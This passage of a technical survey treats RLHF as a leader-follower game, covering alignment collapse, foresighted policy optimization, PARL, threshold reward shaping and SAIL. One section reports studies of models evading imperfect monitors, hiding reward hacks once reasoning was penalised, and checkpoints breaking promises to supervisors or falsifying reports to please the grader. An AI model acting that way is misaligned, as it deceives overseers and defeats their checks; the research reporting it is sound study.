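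That movement matters to the policy only if it changes the average score. Let ḡ be the gradient of the score with respect to φ, averaged over the policy's responses. Then ḡ · I(x, y) is the change in the policy's average score when response y counts slightly more in the reward model's training. Adding this to the current score gives what the paper calls the effective reward:

r(x, y) + ḡ · I(x, y).

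The leader's full gradient equals an ordinary policy gradient computed on the effective reward. With squared error, the effective reward's added term is −(r − U) · ḡᵀH⁻¹∇φ r, which is zero for any response that the reward model scores correctly. If retraining made every score correct, standard training would lose nothing.

### A reward model that is right about every response it sees

A constructed example shows how standard training can fail even when the reward model fits its training data perfectly. Suppose a response is a single number y with true utility y(2 − y), which peaks at 1 when y = 1 and falls to 0 when y = 2. The policy always outputs θ, and the reward model scores a response as φy. After every policy update, the developer refits the reward model to match the true utility at θ, so φθ = θ(2 − θ) and therefore φ = 2 − θ.

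The usual gradient holds φ fixed, so it equals the slope of φy, which is 2 − θ. This is positive until θ = 2, so a policy that starts at 0.5 passes the best response and stops at 2, where utility is 0. The full gradient accounts for the refit, after which the policy's score is θ(2 − θ). The slope of this score is 2 − 2θ, so the policy stops at θ = 1, where utility is 1. The full gradient minus the usual one is −θ, the response term.

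At θ = 1, the reward model gives the correct score of 1, but its slope is 1 when the true slope is 0. Standard training therefore increases y. The next refit corrects the score at the new output but again leaves the slope too steep.

A reward model with the right local slope removes the gap. Suppose it scores responses as a + by, and the developer fits it to two outputs equally far from θ, one on each side. The line through these points on the utility curve has a slope of exactly 2 − 2θ, so the usual gradient now stops at θ = 1. The response term is zero because the changes in a and b cancel at θ. A larger model, φ₁y + φ₂y², could match the utility everywhere, but only if its training data contain at least two different nonzero outputs. If the developer fits it only to the latest output, many pairs of φ₁ and φ₂ fit equally well, and some give the wrong slope.

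Gauthier and colleagues use the term "alignment collapse" for cases where standard training fails to reach the Stackelberg solution and the policy ends up producing responses with high scores but low utility. They describe the mechanism in two ways. In the main text, retraining on exploitative responses reinforces the reward model's errors. In an appendix, the reward model does correct each overestimate, but by then the policy has moved to responses that the reward model has not yet learned to score. The example above follows the appendix account, because each refit removes the current error without stopping the drift.

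### When collapse appears in simulation

The paper's simplest simulation represents a response as 50 numbers, of which only three affect utility. The reward model is linear, so it cannot represent the true utility, which has a sharp peak. Under standard training, the policy puts more and more weight on the other 47 numbers, and its utility falls. The paper proves that in an idealized version, where the policy jumps to its exact optimum each round, the policy never leaves the line set by the reward model's initial weights. Under some conditions on the step sizes, it settles past the best point on that line, the same overshoot as in the one-number example.

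A larger simulation uses 10 numbers and a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units as the reward model. In each of its 4,000 rounds, the policy takes 15 steps and the reward model trains on the 50 most recent responses. The standard policy moves toward the peak, then drifts away. A policy with a version of the steering term converges close to the peak, and the result holds across five random seeds.

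In the same simulation, two changes other than adding the steering term also helped. Enlarging the reward model's hidden layers from 32 to 256 units largely eliminated the collapse under standard training. The gap shrank when the reward model could better represent the true utility, as the one-number example would suggest. Keeping every past response in the training data also let the small reward model guide the policy close to the optimum, but keeping only the last 1, 50 or 500 did not reliably prevent collapse.

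### Whether the steering term corrects errors

Gauthier and colleagues say that a policy following the full gradient is naturally self-correcting, because the steering term discounts responses that the reward model overestimates. This conflicts with their remark that responses earn a bonus for pushing the reward model toward overestimating them.

The steering term multiplies the error, −(r − U), by the factor ḡᵀH⁻¹∇φ r, whose sign determines whether an overestimated response receives a penalty or a bonus. The factor is positive when a parameter change that raises the response's own score also raises the policy's average score. Overestimated responses then receive a penalty, as the paper claims. If the factor is negative, retraining lowers the overestimated response's score but raises the scores of other responses, and the overestimated response receives a bonus.

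A second constructed example shows how much damage this can do. The policy chooses between response A, with utility 1, and response B, with utility −5. The reward model has a single parameter, φ, and scores A at φ and B at −φ. If the policy picks A with probability p, the least-squares fit is φ = p + 5(1 − p). A always scores higher than B under standard training, so the policy learns to pick A every time, and utility is 1.

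The full objective is the average score after retraining, (2p − 1)(5 − 4p), which is highest at p = 0.875. The policy then gives the terrible answer, B, one time in eight, because the labels on those answers raise A's score from 1 to 1.5. Its average score rises from 1 to 1.125, while its average utility falls to 0.25. The reward model overestimates B by 3.5, but the steering term gives B a bonus of 2.625. In this example, the policy serves people better if it ignores the reward model's response. Some methods deliberately leave out the steering term because of this concern.

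The self-correcting account holds if the reward model minimizes squared error and has a freely adjustable intercept, because its average error on the policy's responses is then zero after retraining. The average score equals the average utility, so a policy that maximizes one maximizes the other, apart from the KL penalty. The y(2 − y) example gets the same result without an intercept because the refit is exact, but the reward model for A and B has no such intercept. The condition also does not carry over to reward models trained on comparisons, because adding a constant to every score leaves their loss unchanged. The paper relies on the linear case and on experiments, and has no general theorem that the Stackelberg solution has higher utility than the standard one.

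### Foresighted policy optimization

The paper's correction, foresighted policy optimization (FPO), adds the steering term to the policy's objective with a weight γ. Computing the exact term would require the inverse of the reward model's curvature matrix, so the practical version makes three approximations. It treats the curvature matrix as the identity, replaces the average gradient ḡ with the gradient of the response's own score, and uses the reward model's current parameters instead of its best response. With squared error, the correction becomes

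−γ (r − U) ‖∇φ r‖².

Up to a constant, this is how much training on a response changes that response's own score, as estimated by TracIn, a method for tracing a model's predictions back to its training data. Computing it takes one extra gradient evaluation per response.

Replacing ḡ also changes the incentive. The factor ‖∇φ r‖² is never negative, so the approximate correction always penalizes overestimates. For response B above, the exact bonus of 2.625 becomes a penalty of 3.5 before weighting by γ. The approximation has the self-correcting property that the exact term lacks, so good results with FPO are not evidence that a policy following the exact term would behave well.

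The approximation also makes the result sensitive to γ. In the y(2 − y) example, the approximate response term in the gradient is −γθ³, while the exact term is −θ. With γ = 1, the policy stops at exactly θ = 1. With γ = 0.1 it stops at θ = 1.59, where utility is 0.65, and with γ = 10 it stops at θ = 0.53, where utility is 0.78.

A more basic difficulty is that the correction contains U, which developers don't know. The paper therefore proposes a lookahead version that uses only the reward model's own scores. When the reward model takes one gradient step on a response, the change in that response's score is approximately proportional to the correction, so the policy can use r_t − r_(t−1), the difference between its scores from two consecutive versions of the reward model. A score that has just fallen suggests that the reward model had overestimated the response. For comparisons, the same method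 can be used to estimate how overconfident the reward model is that people prefer one response to another.

This estimate becomes zero once the reward model stops changing. The lookahead correction can help during training, but in the y(2 − y) example it only slows the policy down. The policy still stops at θ = 2, because φ is constant there and the correction is zero.

### The test on a language model

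For a more realistic test, Gauthier and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a language model of about a billion parameters, for 500 rounds. In each round, the policy wrote eight candidate answers to one prompt, each at most 32 tokens long. Standard training picked the candidate with the highest score and trained the policy to produce it. The FPO versions added their correction to the scores before picking. The reward model was a smaller network, DeBERTa-v3-base, with only its final layer trainable.

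A frozen copy of the starting model replaced human judges. It assigned higher utility to answers it found more probable, and the reward model learned from the resulting preferences. The policy could consult the frozen model when choosing among candidate answers in the relaxed version of FPO, but not in the lookahead version.

Each trained model then answered the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that often lead to false answers. Another language model, Qwen3.5-9B, compared pairs of answers without labels showing which model had written each one.

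| Comparison | First wins | Second wins | Ties | First's share, without ties | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed FPO vs. standard | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% | 1.5 × 10⁻¹² |
| Lookahead FPO vs. standard | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% | 0.029 |
| Relaxed FPO vs. lookahead FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% | 8 × 10⁻¹⁷ |

The relaxed version's lead is large, but two things other than foresight could plausibly explain it. First, the relaxed policy had direct access to the oracle's judgment of each candidate, while the standard policy had only the reward model's scores. The paper does not test a policy that picks candidates by the oracle's judgment alone, which would have been a useful control. Second, the oracle is a copy of the starting model, so the correction favors answers that are likely under that model. The gain may therefore come partly from staying closer to the starting model,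 which the paper also leaves out of its comparisons.

The lookahead version is a fairer test, and its advantage is small. Nearly half the questions ended in ties, and a two-sided test would double the p-value to 0.057. On the 59 questions that the paper classes as adversarial, the lookahead version won 21 to 17. The training runs used a single random seed, so the p-values reflect variation between questions but not between runs. The estimate worked fairly well during training, matching the oracle on the direction of the reward model's error for 92.7% of candidates. The correction changed which answer the policy trained on in 224 of the 500 rounds.

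Some of the relaxed version's answers were cautious rather than correct. It declined to say what percentage of the brain people use, and it could not name the United Arab Emirates from a description. The judge had instructions to punish confident falsehoods, so declining to answer may have been a good strategy. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, all three models scored about 49%.

The theory also assumes that the reward model's loss is strongly convex, but in the paper's 10-number simulation, the loss curved downward in at least one direction at all 81 checkpoints examined. Corrections computed with and without the inverse curvature matrix still pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.956. That supports dropping the matrix, but when the loss is not convex, even the formula with the matrix may not describe the reward model's best response.

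The language-model experiment largely avoids this problem because it fits only a final linear layer to comparisons, which is a convex optimization. However, this also leaves the reward model with little capacity to correct itself, and collapse in the simulations was most severe under that condition. A developer who retrains the whole reward model may see less collapse and would have weaker theoretical grounds for the correction.

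### Nested training and repeated retraining

According to Gauthier and colleagues, Makar-Limanov, Prakash, Goktas, Ayanian and Greenwald introduced the ordering with the policy as leader in a 2024 workshop paper on the STA-RLHF algorithm. The algorithm uses nested updates, in which the reward model trains further between the policy's steps, but the paper does not derive the steering term analytically. Nesting alone would not fix the y(2 − y) example, because the reward model there already responds perfectly after every step.

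Four of those five researchers later worked on computing a response term for a related pair of learners. In *Bilevel Policy Optimization with Nyström Hypergradients*, Prakash, He and colleagues (2025) treat a reinforcement learning policy as the leader and its critic, a network that predicts future reward, as the follower. They report that the conjugate gradient method, a common way to avoid inverting the curvature matrix, can give arbitrarily bad estimates when the follower's loss is nearly flat in some directions and steep in others. Their method instead builds a low-rank approximation of the matrix from a sample of its columns, and it matched or outperformed PPO on a range of control tasks. They did not test it on a retrained reward model, but it is a compromise between computing the exact steering term and assuming, as FPO does, that the curvature matrix is the identity.

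Other evidence suggests that ordinary retraining often works without any steering term. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of retraining with a 410-million-parameter policy and reward models of 70 and 160 million parameters. A 7-billion-parameter reward model simulated the human judge. In the first round, the judge's scores fell below zero once the policy had moved far from its starting point, but after four rounds they stayed positive at the same distance. The gap between the reward model's scores and the judge's narrowed each round, though most methods gained little after the third and slight overoptimization remained.

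The details of the loop made a large difference. Training each reward model on the preference data from all rounds and restarting the policy from its original version every time worked best. When the policy instead continued from the previous round, it overoptimized again in the second round and did not recover. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to the policy's responses becoming less varied. The simulations of alignment collapse also carry the policy over, and keeping all past data helped in both papers. However, restarting the policy loses the benefit of continued training. A slow drift also has much less time to build up over four rounds than over 4,000.

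Pooling data may not always help. Krishna and Sahoo (2024), in *Solving the Inverse Alignment Problem for Efficient RLHF*, hypothesize that large datasets combining responses from many sources average out the reward model's scores and so weaken the training signal. This does not contradict the result above, because Wolf and colleagues pooled data only from earlier rounds of the same training process.

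The policy's ability to find the reward model's errors can also be useful. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) trains two policies on how much a group of preference models disagree about a pair of responses. One policy writes a response meant to leave little room for disagreement, and the other writes an alternative meant to maximize it. The resulting pairs are candidates for new human labels. In small experiments with a simulated judge, training increased the share of pairs on which the models disagreed strongly and their average prediction contradicted the judge's preference. Disagreement is only a proxy for error, because all the models can make the same mistake.

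### Who leads in RLHF

Researchers who cast the policy as leader differ in their choice of follower. *Stackelberg Self-Annotation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the retrained reward model with the worst set of preferences within a fixed distance ε of the observed ones. The method limits the policy's regret, its shortfall from the best achievable result, to an amount proportional to ε. It protects against noisy labels but does not model how a reward model learns from the policy's outputs.

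*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) reverses the roles. The leader is the designer, who chooses the reward model and the strength of the KL penalty, and the follower is the policy that optimizes against them. Reward hacking is then the follower exploiting the leader's badly specified commitment. *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* also makes the parameters that determine the reward the leader.

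In practice, the policy or the reward model becomes a leader only if the developer makes its update account for the other's response. The training loop itself does this for neither model, so it does not determine which one leads.

That decision matters because anticipating the follower's response serves the leader's objective. When the policy leads, that objective is the score it will receive after retraining, which can rise while utility falls, as the example with responses A and B shows. The objective can instead be the human utility of the policy that a given reward would produce if the reward designer leads.

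## Reward design: the policy responds to the reward

A reward designer who acts as the leader has to choose a reward based on the policy it will produce. The designer may want to predict human preferences accurately or to give people the highest utility, and these aims can require different rewards.

### PARL: fitting a reward to the policy it produces

In *PARL*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) present what they believe is the first formulation of RLHF as a bilevel problem. The upper level chooses the reward's parameters ν. The lower level trains a policy with parameters θ until it is optimal for that reward, which gives θ*(ν). The designer then judges the reward by the trajectories (sequences of states and actions) that this policy produces.

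For RLHF, the upper level fits the reward by maximizing the average log-likelihood of annotators' choices under the Bradley-Terry model. The annotators compare pairs of trajectories from the policy that is optimal for that reward, so changing the reward changes the policy and the trajectories. Earlier pipelines treat the collected trajectories as a fixed dataset when they refit the reward.

Let U(τ) be the designer's evaluation of a trajectory τ, which may itself depend on ν. The gradient of its average over the policy's trajectories is

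average of [U(τ) · Σ ∇ν log π(a | s)] + average of ∇ν U(τ),

where π is the optimal policy for ν and the sum runs over the states s and actions a in the trajectory. Chakraborty and colleagues identify two things missing from earlier pipelines. The first is the score-function term, ∇ν log π, which measures how a change in the reward makes each action more or less likely. It produces the left-hand average, which is the response term of this problem. The second is the distribution behind both averages. A stored dataset comes from policies trained on older rewards, so a pipeline that uses it computes even the ordinary fitting gradient, on the right, at the wrong response.

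The score-function term requires the implicit differentiation described earlier, with the policy's expected reward V in place of the follower's cost:

∇ν log π = −∇²νθ V [∇²θθ V]⁻¹ ∇θ log π.

In each round, the paper's algorithm, A-PARL, approximates the optimal policy with K policy-gradient steps, then updates the reward once. Over T rounds, the average squared gradient of the designer's objective shrinks in proportion to 1/T, so the algorithm approaches a stationary point. The proof assumes that the optimal policy is unique, that the eigenvalues of the curvature matrix stay away from zero, and that the algorithm has exact values for all gradients and matrices.

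The paper's formula for the curvature matrix is also incomplete. It averages the reward times the second derivative of the log-probabilities, but changing θ also changes which trajectories the policy visits, which adds another term. Suppose a policy chooses with equal probability between an action that earns 1 and an action that earns 0, and θ is the log-odds of choosing the first. The formula gives a curvature of −0.125, but the true curvature is 0. PARL corrects the same kind of omission in the reward update.

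The experiments come from an earlier stage of preference learning and use simulated robots and annotators. The robots had to walk in the DeepMind control suite, and open a door and press a button in the Meta-World benchmark. The simulated annotators compared trajectories by their true reward, with some mistakes and short-sightedness added. A-PARL came close to the returns of a policy trained on the true reward and needed up to 63% fewer samples than existing methods. After 500,000 steps, its policy could open the door, while the policy trained with PEBBLE, a leading method at the time, got stuck. The experiments compare whole algorithms, so they do not separate the effect of the score-function term from the effect of more up-to-date trajectories.

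### When a better fit gives a worse policy

Restoring the response term helps the designer reach its objective, but in PARL's version of RLHF that objective is to predict annotators' choices accurately. A constructed example shows how this can work against people. There are two responses, A and B, and annotators choose A over B 90% of the time. The reference model produces each equally often, and the KL penalty has weight 1. If the reward model scores A d points higher than B, the policy produces A with probability σ(d), which is also the reward model's predicted probability that annotators choose A.

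Fitting the reward model to a fixed set of comparisons between A and B gives d = 2.2, and the policy produces A 90% of the time. But when both responses in each pair come from the policy, many pairs are A against A, where the annotator's choice is a coin flip that the reward model predicts worse than any other choice. The designer can raise the average log-likelihood by lowering d, which makes the policy less consistent and mixed pairs more common. The average log-likelihood is highest when d is about 1.1, where it rises from −0.627 to −0.582, but the policy produces A only 75% of the time.

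Exact duplicates are rare among long trajectories, but a well-trained policy will often produce pairs of nearly equal quality, which are also hard to predict. The problem comes from the choice of upper-level objective, and PARL's general formulation allows others, including a direct measure of how good the policy's behavior is.

*Contextual Bilevel Reinforcement Learning for Incentive Alignment* (Thoma, Pasztor and colleagues, 2024) develops this more general problem, in which the leader can face many followers with different preferences. In one application, a principal offers bonus rewards to a population of agents and cares only about its own payoff from what they do. As in the method of Kudo and colleagues, an entropy bonus lets the leader estimate the response term from the followers' trajectories alone. The number of leader updates needed to reduce the gradient's size to δ grows with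 1/δ⁴ when the gradient is estimated from samples, compared with 1/δ² when it is exact. In experiments on reward shaping and tax design, the sampling noise sometimes helped the leader avoid local minima.

### Why the true utilities can be the wrong reward

Wang and colleagues make the user's average utility the designer's objective. They consider PARL's curvature matrix impractical for language models and avoid it by using the formula for the optimal KL-penalized policy. The same formula can reduce PARL's problem to one level. Their main point is that the rewards don't have to equal the user's utilities. If the base model is much more likely to produce responses that the user dislikes, the KL penalty preserves part of that bias, and a different reward can counteract it.

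In their example, the base model answers a political question with a left-leaning response 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user's utility is 1 for the left-leaning response and 2 for the neutral one. With a penalty weight of 1, using these utilities as rewards raises the share of neutral responses to 23%, for an expected utility of 1.23. Rewards of 0 and 3 raise that share to 69% and the expected utility to 1.69. However, the gap between these rewards is three times as large, which has the same effect as cutting the penalty weight to a third.

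A constructed example with three responses shows the effects of the reward's shape and size separately. The base model produces the responses with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their utilities are 0, 0.5 and 1. The penalty weight is 1, and all rewards must lie between 0 and 1. The table shows the optimal policy that the formula gives for each of four sets of rewards.

| Rewards | Policy's probabilities | Expected utility | KL divergence from base |
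|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.600, 0.300, 0.100 | 0.250 | 0 |
| 0, 0.5, 1 (true utilities) | 0.439, 0.362, 0.199 | 0.380 | 0.068 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0.356, 0.483, 0.161 | 0.403 | 0.121 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.512, 0.256, 0.232 | 0.360 | 0.073 |

Overstating the value of the middle response raises the expected utility from 0.380 to 0.403. The policy produces the best response less often, but the resulting loss is smaller than the gain from producing the worst response less often.

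Differentiating the policy's formula explains this. If response i has probability p and utility u, and the policy's average utility is ū, then raising the reward for i changes the average utility at the rate

p(u − ū)/β.

The gradient with respect to a response's reward is positive whenever that response's utility is above the policy's average. When the rewards equal the true utilities, the average is 0.380, so the designer gains by raising the reward for the middle response above its true utility of 0.5. The whole gradient comes from how the policy changes with the rewards, because the user's utility depends on the responses and not on the rewards. A designer who treated the policy as fixed would conclude that changing the rewards made no difference.

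Misstating the utilities can help the designer here because the policy maximizes reward minus a KL penalty, while the designer counts only utility. If the designer also subtracted the KL divergence, with the same weight, then rewards equal to the utilities would give the policy and the designer the same objective, and no other rewards could do better. In the example, utility minus KL divergence is about 0.31 with the true utilities and 0.28 with rewards of 0, 1 and 1.

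The designer could lower the penalty weight instead of reshaping the reward. With the true utilities and a weight of 0.76, the policy is as far from the base model as it is with rewards of 0, 1 and 1, but its expected utility is 0.426 instead of 0.403. In general, for any given KL divergence, some penalty weight makes the true utilities the best possible reward. Reshaping therefore helps when the penalty weight and the range of rewards are fixed, but it is not the most efficient way to trade closeness to the base model for utility.

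### The threshold reward

Wang and colleagues prove that when rewards must lie between 0 and a bound B, the optimal reward uses a threshold m for each prompt. Responses with utility above m receive B, and those below it receive 0. The threshold equals the average utility of the policy that results from this reward.

The derivative above shows that raising the reward for any better-than-average response increases the average utility, so the designer raises that reward to B and lowers the reward for any worse-than-average response to 0. In the three-response example, the threshold is 0.403, so the responses worth 0.5 and 1 both receive the full reward. Rewards of 0, 0 and 1 fail the condition because they would require a threshold of at least 0.5, but the resulting policy's average utility is only 0.360.

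The threshold is the value of m at which the average of w(u − m) over the base model's responses is zero, where w is exp(B/β) for responses with utility u of at least m and 1 for the others. Finding it therefore doesn't require training a policy for each candidate threshold. In the example, the condition is −0.6m + e(0.25 − 0.4m) = 0, so m = 0.403. The average falls steadily as m rises, so bisection can find the threshold by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. In practice, the method estimates the average from a small sample of the base model's responses.

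Wang and colleagues use a smooth version of the threshold in their experiments, B · σ(α(u − m)), because the hard threshold gives very different rewards to responses just above and just below it. At α = 0 every response gets the same reward and the policy doesn't change. As α grows, the expected utility approaches that of the hard threshold. They also prove that if the utilities lie within the bound, some value of α does at least as well as using the utilities themselves.

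All of these results assume that the designer knows the user's utility. Suppose the middle response in the example is really worth 0.2, but the reward model estimates it at 0.5. The threshold reward then gives a true expected utility of 0.258, while using the estimated utilities directly as the reward gives 0.271. Wang and colleagues report that their method is robust to noise in the reward model, but the error in this example is systematic and moves a response above the threshold.

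### Results on language models

Wang and colleagues tested the method by steering models during generation, without changing the models' weights. They used two existing steering methods: ARGS, which adjusts the choice of each token using a reward model's scores, and controlled decoding, which trains a network to predict the final reward of a partly written response. The language models were Qwen3-8B and Llama3-8B-Instruct, the prompts came from the preference datasets HH-RLHF and SHP, and a public reward model stood in for the user's utility. The table gives that reward model's average scores. The heuristics rescale rewards by the sample's minimum and maximum or by its mean and standard deviation.

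| Setting | Base model | Steered, unshaped reward | Better of two heuristics | Threshold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, HH-RLHF, ARGS | 2.76 | 3.23 | 3.24 | 3.33 |
| Qwen, HH-RLHF, controlled decoding | 2.76 | 3.09 | 3.17 | 3.23 |
| Qwen, SHP, ARGS | 2.95 | 3.26 | 3.15 | 3.40 |
| Qwen, SHP, controlled decoding | 2.95 | 3.10 | 3.09 | 3.37 |
| Llama, HH-RLHF, ARGS | −0.24 | 1.87 | 1.84 | 2.04 |
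| Llama, SHP, ARGS | 1.62 | 2.97 | 3.20 | 3.29 |

The threshold reward scored highest in all six settings and barely changed the responses' diversity or coherence. Controlled decoding did not improve Llama even with an unshaped reward, so the paper leaves out those two settings. The position of the threshold also mattered. On SHP with Qwen, moving the threshold to the average utility of the sampled base responses lowered the score from 3.40 to 3.30 under ARGS and from 3.37 to 3.18 under controlled decoding.

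The comparison was fairly demanding because Wang and colleagues tuned the penalty weight for the unshaped reward and used that weight for every method. In the exact theory, an unshaped reward with the right weight cannot do worse than a shaped one at the same distance from the base model. The gains must therefore come from moving further from the base model or from something outside the theory, such as errors in the steering methods' estimates. The threshold method also had two more settings to tune, B and α.

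On average, GPT-4 judged the threshold method's responses at least as good as those from the unshaped reward in 66.8% of comparisons, with a range of 59.3% to 75.3% across settings. Because this measure counts ties in the method's favor, two equally good methods would each score 66.7% if a third of the comparisons were ties, so the result is weaker evidence than a two-to-one margin of wins. For a 128-token response, ARGS spent about 0.03 seconds finding thresholds, which is negligible compared with the average response time of 14 seconds.

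### Policies that adapt to the grader

The threshold result relies on a formula for the policy's response. Designers of large-scale training runs have no such formula, and policies can respond in ways they did not plan for. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyzes an agent that is rewarded for completing a task and penalized when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. Suppose a violation earns one extra point, and the monitor catches half of all violations and subtracts three points each time. A violation then loses half a point on average. If further training helps the agent evade the monitor, so that only one violation in five is caught, a violation gains 0.4 points on average. A designer who sets the penalty using the current detection rate is treating the follower's policy as fixed, even though training can change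 it.

Baum also argues that separate alignment training may not solve this, because an agent that can tell the two kinds of training apart can learn to obey safety rules in only one. The paper analyzes incentives, so it shows what reward optimization favors but does not measure how far a trained model will follow those incentives.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means taking shortcuts that earn reward without doing the task as intended. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent, but signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose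 from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the signs in the solutions track the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. On that assumption, silent hacks rose from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones fell only from about 89 to 80. The 61% drop in terminology therefore greatly overstates the change in behavior. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often throughout training, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the result as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

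The policy moved toward a best response but did not reach one. If silence carries no penalty, a fully optimized policy would keep every hack that raises its reward and mention none of them, yet this model still mentioned nearly two-thirds. Training made the penalized words less likely while the hacks continued to earn reward, so the result doesn't show that the model meant to hide anything.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, in which the grader rewards one coding style and users prefer another. They trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. The difference in how often the two copies use a style shows whose preference the model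 follows. The documents give users a different preference from the grader's because a model that learned only the grader's preference might assume that users shared it.

They applied this test to four checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. When the conflict was between two parties other than the grader, the results changed much less across checkpoints. The shift toward the grader was clear on short Python problems and on a task involving a promise to a supervisor, but the evidence was mixed on two other evaluations.

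The promise task also tested honesty by making the model promise not to use a certain tool, then either break the promise or fail the task. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time after learning that the grader rewarded task completion and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, but only 9% of the time after learning the reverse. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, showed the same pattern.

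To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the measurement identified the right party each time. On the other three evaluations, the model trained to please users slightly favored the grader, which they attribute to weaker training and the original model's existing bias. The size of a gap is therefore harder to interpret than its change over a training run.

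These experiments changed the model's beliefs about the reward without training it on a new one. In the reward-design problem, the policy instead adapts through optimization on the reward it receives. The late checkpoint's behavior is evidence that some policies can also respond to information about the grader, such as a description in a document, but it is not evidence that the response is optimal for either the real reward or the described one.

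The results also apply when best responses tie. A policy that does what its developers intend and one that does what it expects the grader to reward can earn the same reward throughout training, as long as the grader rewards the intended behavior. They behave differently only when the grader is wrong or absent. When their rewards are the same, which policy emerges depends on the training process. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, 2026) introduces a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments, including reward-seeking. Adding environments is a standard way to correct a policy that has learned the wrong goal, but if this prediction is right, it could also make reward-seeking more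 likely.

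## Online preference optimization: a reduction to one objective

With a KL penalty, the policy's best response has a formula that a designer can use to remove the nested problem from online RLHF. *SAIL* (Ding, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) does this without approximation, which makes it the strongest case for collapsing a leader-follower problem into a single objective. However, an exact reduction also preserves any flaw in the leader's objective.

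### From two levels to one

In the bilevel form of online RLHF, as in PARL, the leader chooses the reward r that best predicts annotators' choices between responses from the policy that is optimal for r. The follower is that policy, which maximizes its average reward minus β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Earlier sections used the formula for the follower's optimum, π*, without deriving it. To check it, take the version solved for the reward, r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x), and insert it into the follower's objective for an arbitrary policy π. The objective becomes

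β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*).

The left part does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The optimum is therefore π*, and any other policy π has an objective value exactly β KL(π ‖ π*) lower.

Ding and colleagues put the same expression into the leader's objective. As in DPO, Z(x) cancels, which leaves a single objective in the policy's parameters θ:

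J(θ) = average of log σ(β log(πθ(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(πθ(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x))),

where y_w is the preferred response and the policy πθ itself generates both. This is DPO's objective, except that DPO takes its pairs from a fixed dataset. The substitution also removes the inverse curvature matrix that PARL requires.

### When the substitution is valid

Ding and colleagues point out that this step does not work for bilevel problems in general. It relies on a one-to-one relation between rewards and optimal policies, apart from a constant added to the reward for each prompt. Without the KL penalty, an optimal policy would produce only the highest-scoring response, so the other scores could not be recovered from its probabilities.

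The relation also assumes that the policy is exactly optimal. If a designer trains a policy on a known reward and then estimates that reward from the policy's probabilities, the error for each response is β log(π/π*), apart from the constant. The policy's objective value falls short of the optimum by β KL(π ‖ π*), which is the average of this error over the policy's own responses. A nearly optimal policy can therefore still imply a very wrong reward for a response it rarely produces. Suppose β = 1 and the reference model produces two equally good responses 99% and 1% of the time. The optimal policy produces them at the same rates. A policy that produces the rare response only 0.01% of the time falls short of the optimum by less than 0.01, but its probabilities imply that people prefer the common response 99% of the time instead of 50%.

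SAIL avoids this error because it has no separate reward for the policy to match. Any policy that gives every response nonzero probability is exactly optimal for the reward that its own probabilities imply. If training stops early, the implied reward may be wrong, but the policy is still optimal for it.

DPO can also go wrong because a neural network cannot represent every policy, and so cannot express every reward. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example with three responses whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The policy has one parameter, θ, which starts at 0, and it produces the responses with probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. Nearly all the comparisons in the dataset are between the first and third responses, and people usually prefer the first. DPO fits these comparisons by raising θ, which makes the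 second response, the best one, less likely.

With β = 1 and only those comparisons, θ ends at 1, and the best response's share falls from 33% to 9%. Maximizing the true reward minus the KL penalty over the same policies gives θ ≈ −1 and a share of 66%. More data of the same kind would not help DPO, but continuing to draw pairs from the current policy would. Many of those pairs include the best response, and its share settles at about 63%.

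The algebra requires only that the designer fits a Bradley-Terry model, whether or not people's preferences follow one. If they don't, the solution depends on which pairs people compare, even with unlimited data. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with an unrestricted policy, DPO has the same optimum under every sampling distribution that covers all responses if and only if preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. The combined preferences of a mixed population generally don't. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) gives an example using a survey question about buying an electric vehicle, where shifting 20% of the sampling probability between answers changed which one DPO's criterion ranked first.

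### The sampling term

The parameters θ affect J in two ways, because they determine both the score of each pair and which pairs the policy produces. Write F for the quantity that J averages, which is the log-probability that the model assigns to the annotators' choice. The gradient is then

average of ∇F + average of F · (∇log πθ(y_w | x) + ∇log πθ(y_l | x)).

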